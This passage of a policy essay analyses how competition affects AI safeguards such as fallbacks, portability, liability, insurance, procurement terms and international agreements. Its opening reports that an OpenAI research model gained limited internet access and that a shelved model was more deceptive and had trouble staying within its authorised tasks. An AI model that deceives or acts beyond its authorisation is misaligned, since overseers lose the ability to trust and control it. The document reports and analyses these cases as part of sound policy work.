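OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The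 Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

A simple reading of the two-firm game would not predict any of this. OpenAI accepted delays that its rivals avoided, and later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But the delays were short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited at most about six weeks longer for a new model. The August response was also milder than the company's framework suggests. The framework called for OpenAI to halt development of a model with critical hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had found only that Astra might be that capable, and it let some of the model's training continue. Five weeks later, customers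 were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

Carrying on would also have done OpenAI unusual harm. It was widely known whose models had broken into Hugging Face, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. In terms of the game, e was probably greater than c + s. A benefits system that closes slightly too many cases creates no such pressure, because for years there is no incident to explain. OpenAI's restraint is therefore an encouraging sign for faults that show up in testing, but it is weak evidence that safeguards against slow harms will survive competition.

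### Liability, insurance and binding rules

Liability raises e by making a company compensate the people it harms. When harms are slow, the payments must be very large to have the same effect. In the earlier example, the company valued a loss six years away with an even chance of going untraced at 0.85. It would keep the practices whatever its rival did only if it expected to pay about 11 more in year 6, which is more than it earns in a year. A smaller company would know in advance that it might go bankrupt instead of paying, so liability would deter it less.

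The EU's revised product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and are due to cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They let people claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses such as a benefit they never received. Claims usually expire ten years after the product reaches the market. The benefits agency's claimants would still have to seek compensation mainly by appealing or suing the agency, and they would need to know that something had gone wrong.

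Insurance could work sooner, because a company pays its premium every year. An extra premium of 2 for companies without a working fallback would have the same effect as the penalty in the game. Insurers set a precedent in cybersecurity when they began demanding better backups and login security after ransomware claims mounted.

Value errors are harder to insure. An insurer needs past claims to set a price, and slow harms have produced few. Many professional liability policies also cover only claims made during the policy year, so the insurer that prices the risk today may not be the one that pays in year 6. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. An exclusion leaves the insured company to bear the loss itself, but it also removes an insurer that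 might have checked for a fallback.

Binding rules in finance are the strongest evidence that competition need not erode these practices. Banks compete fiercely, yet the British operational resilience rules came fully into force in 2025, and the EU's equivalent, DORA, already applies. Shelby points out that a firm can't put off this work to match the AI Act's later timetable. A bank that pays for a tested exit plan loses little business, because its competitors have to pay for one too. Although these rules mainly address interruptions, they show that a regulator can make firms keep spare capacity that each would be tempted to cut.

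### Who pays and who gains

Competition doesn't affect all five practices in the same way, because different people pay for them:

| Practice | Who pays | Who gains | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | The supplier, through later sales | Users who would otherwise meet the fault | Shorter stages |
| Sunset clause | The current supplier, through less certain income | The public and rival suppliers | Mixed, since rivals want a chance to bid |
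| Fallback | The institution, in wages | The people it serves | Strong pressure to cut it |
| Portability | The current supplier, through lost customers | The institution and rival suppliers | Support from rivals, resistance from the current supplier |
| Cap on one supplier's share | The largest supplier, and the institution through extra integration | The institution and smaller suppliers | Fairly favourable |
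| Cap on AI's share | The institution, in wages | The people it serves | Pressure to raise the cap |

A fallback is the practice most exposed to competition because its staff look idle. The benefits agency doesn't compete for claimants, but a finance ministry can compare its costs with those of similar agencies. Handling every claim with AI costs £20 per claim. The 5 per cent holdout raises the average to £24, and keeping 100 officers who decide a quarter of the claims raises it to £40. A table of these costs would make the careful agency look twice as expensive as one that had dismissed all its officers, without showing which could keep operating without its AI.

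Portability has powerful supporters because it benefits every supplier that wants to win customers from another. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Large buyers also support portability. The Pentagon's Emil Michael, who had called reliance on a single model a mistake, told reporters that the "number one idea is to get multiple models", as Vincent reports.

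But easier switching can also worsen the trap. If customers can leave within a week, a supplier that cuts corners can take more business from a careful one, which raises s. Customers can also leave a supplier quickly once its model has harmed people, which raises e. The two effects may roughly cancel out for faults that appear early. When faults are slow to appear, the lower price attracts customers immediately while the harm takes years to drive them away, so portability without any checking could weaken the other safeguards.

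### Procurement terms and common standards

A buyer can remove the advantage of cutting corners by requiring the same safeguards from every bidder. Suppose one company offers to run an agency's AI for £4 million a year, and another asks £4.3 million but includes an annual export test and keeps the previous version running for 12 months. On price alone, the first company wins. If the tender requires both safeguards, the first company has to include their cost in its bid too, so the second is no longer at a disadvantage for offering them. The buyer pays perhaps £300,000 more a year, which is a reasonable price for some chance of successfully rolling back the system or switching suppliers.

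Procurement terms cover portability and version rollback well, but they do little to protect a fallback, because the reserve officers are on the agency's own payroll and no supplier has a reason to defend them. A legislature could protect those officers by funding them from a budget that managers can't spend on anything else, and by publishing the cost of the reserve separately from the cost per claim.

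Competition can produce common technical standards without a regulator. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared way to connect AI models to other software, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within about six months. A customer whose tools use the protocol has fewer connections to rebuild when switching models. This makes it easier to replace one AI with another, but the two may still handle a problem such as a missing payslip differently, and the protocol doesn't help people take over the work.

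### The White House Accord and international limits

According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

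Repeated cooperation is weakened because companies can't easily see whether a rival has dropped its safeguards. Outside auditors could help with this. But a company can leave a voluntary accord without legal penalty, and the three steps cover only the developers' own controls, not whether a customer can return to an earlier version, take its records elsewhere or work without AI. The January standards could sensibly require developers to give notice of model changes and keep the previous version available for a fixed period.

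OpenAI wants to go further. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development in November, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). A week later Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on thresholds for AI's capabilities relative to people's, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details the proposal has no equivalent of the penalty in the game. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it difficult to get all the leading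 developers to agree.

A limit on capability would also leave most of the problem unaddressed. The benefits agency's system only reads files and drafts decisions, so it could stay far below the limit and still become impossible to remove. The part of OpenAI's proposal that would loosen the limits as human abilities grow could still be useful, because by the same logic the limits should tighten if people lose skills by delegating to AI. Developers would then have a reason to care whether their customers' staff stay in practice.

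Another OpenAI proposal would be easier to adapt. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Regulators could ask for similar documentation before a model goes into wide use, including evidence of how its main customers would cope if the developer had to withdraw it. To supply that evidence, the developer would have to ask its customers about their fallbacks.

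International agreement matters most where companies compete across borders. If one country makes its insurers keep reserve staff, foreign insurers that keep none can undercut them, just as the careless company does in the game. Anthropic's policy recommends that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom, and Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for advanced AI. A large market can partly protect itself without a treaty by applying its rules to everyone who sells there, as the EU does with its AI Act, which can cover foreign companies whose systems affect people in the Union.

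Many of the institutions most at risk of lock-in have no foreign competitors. A benefits agency, a court or a local hospital can keep its reserve staff without losing customers to another country, so a national government that wants them to have a fallback can require one and pay for it.
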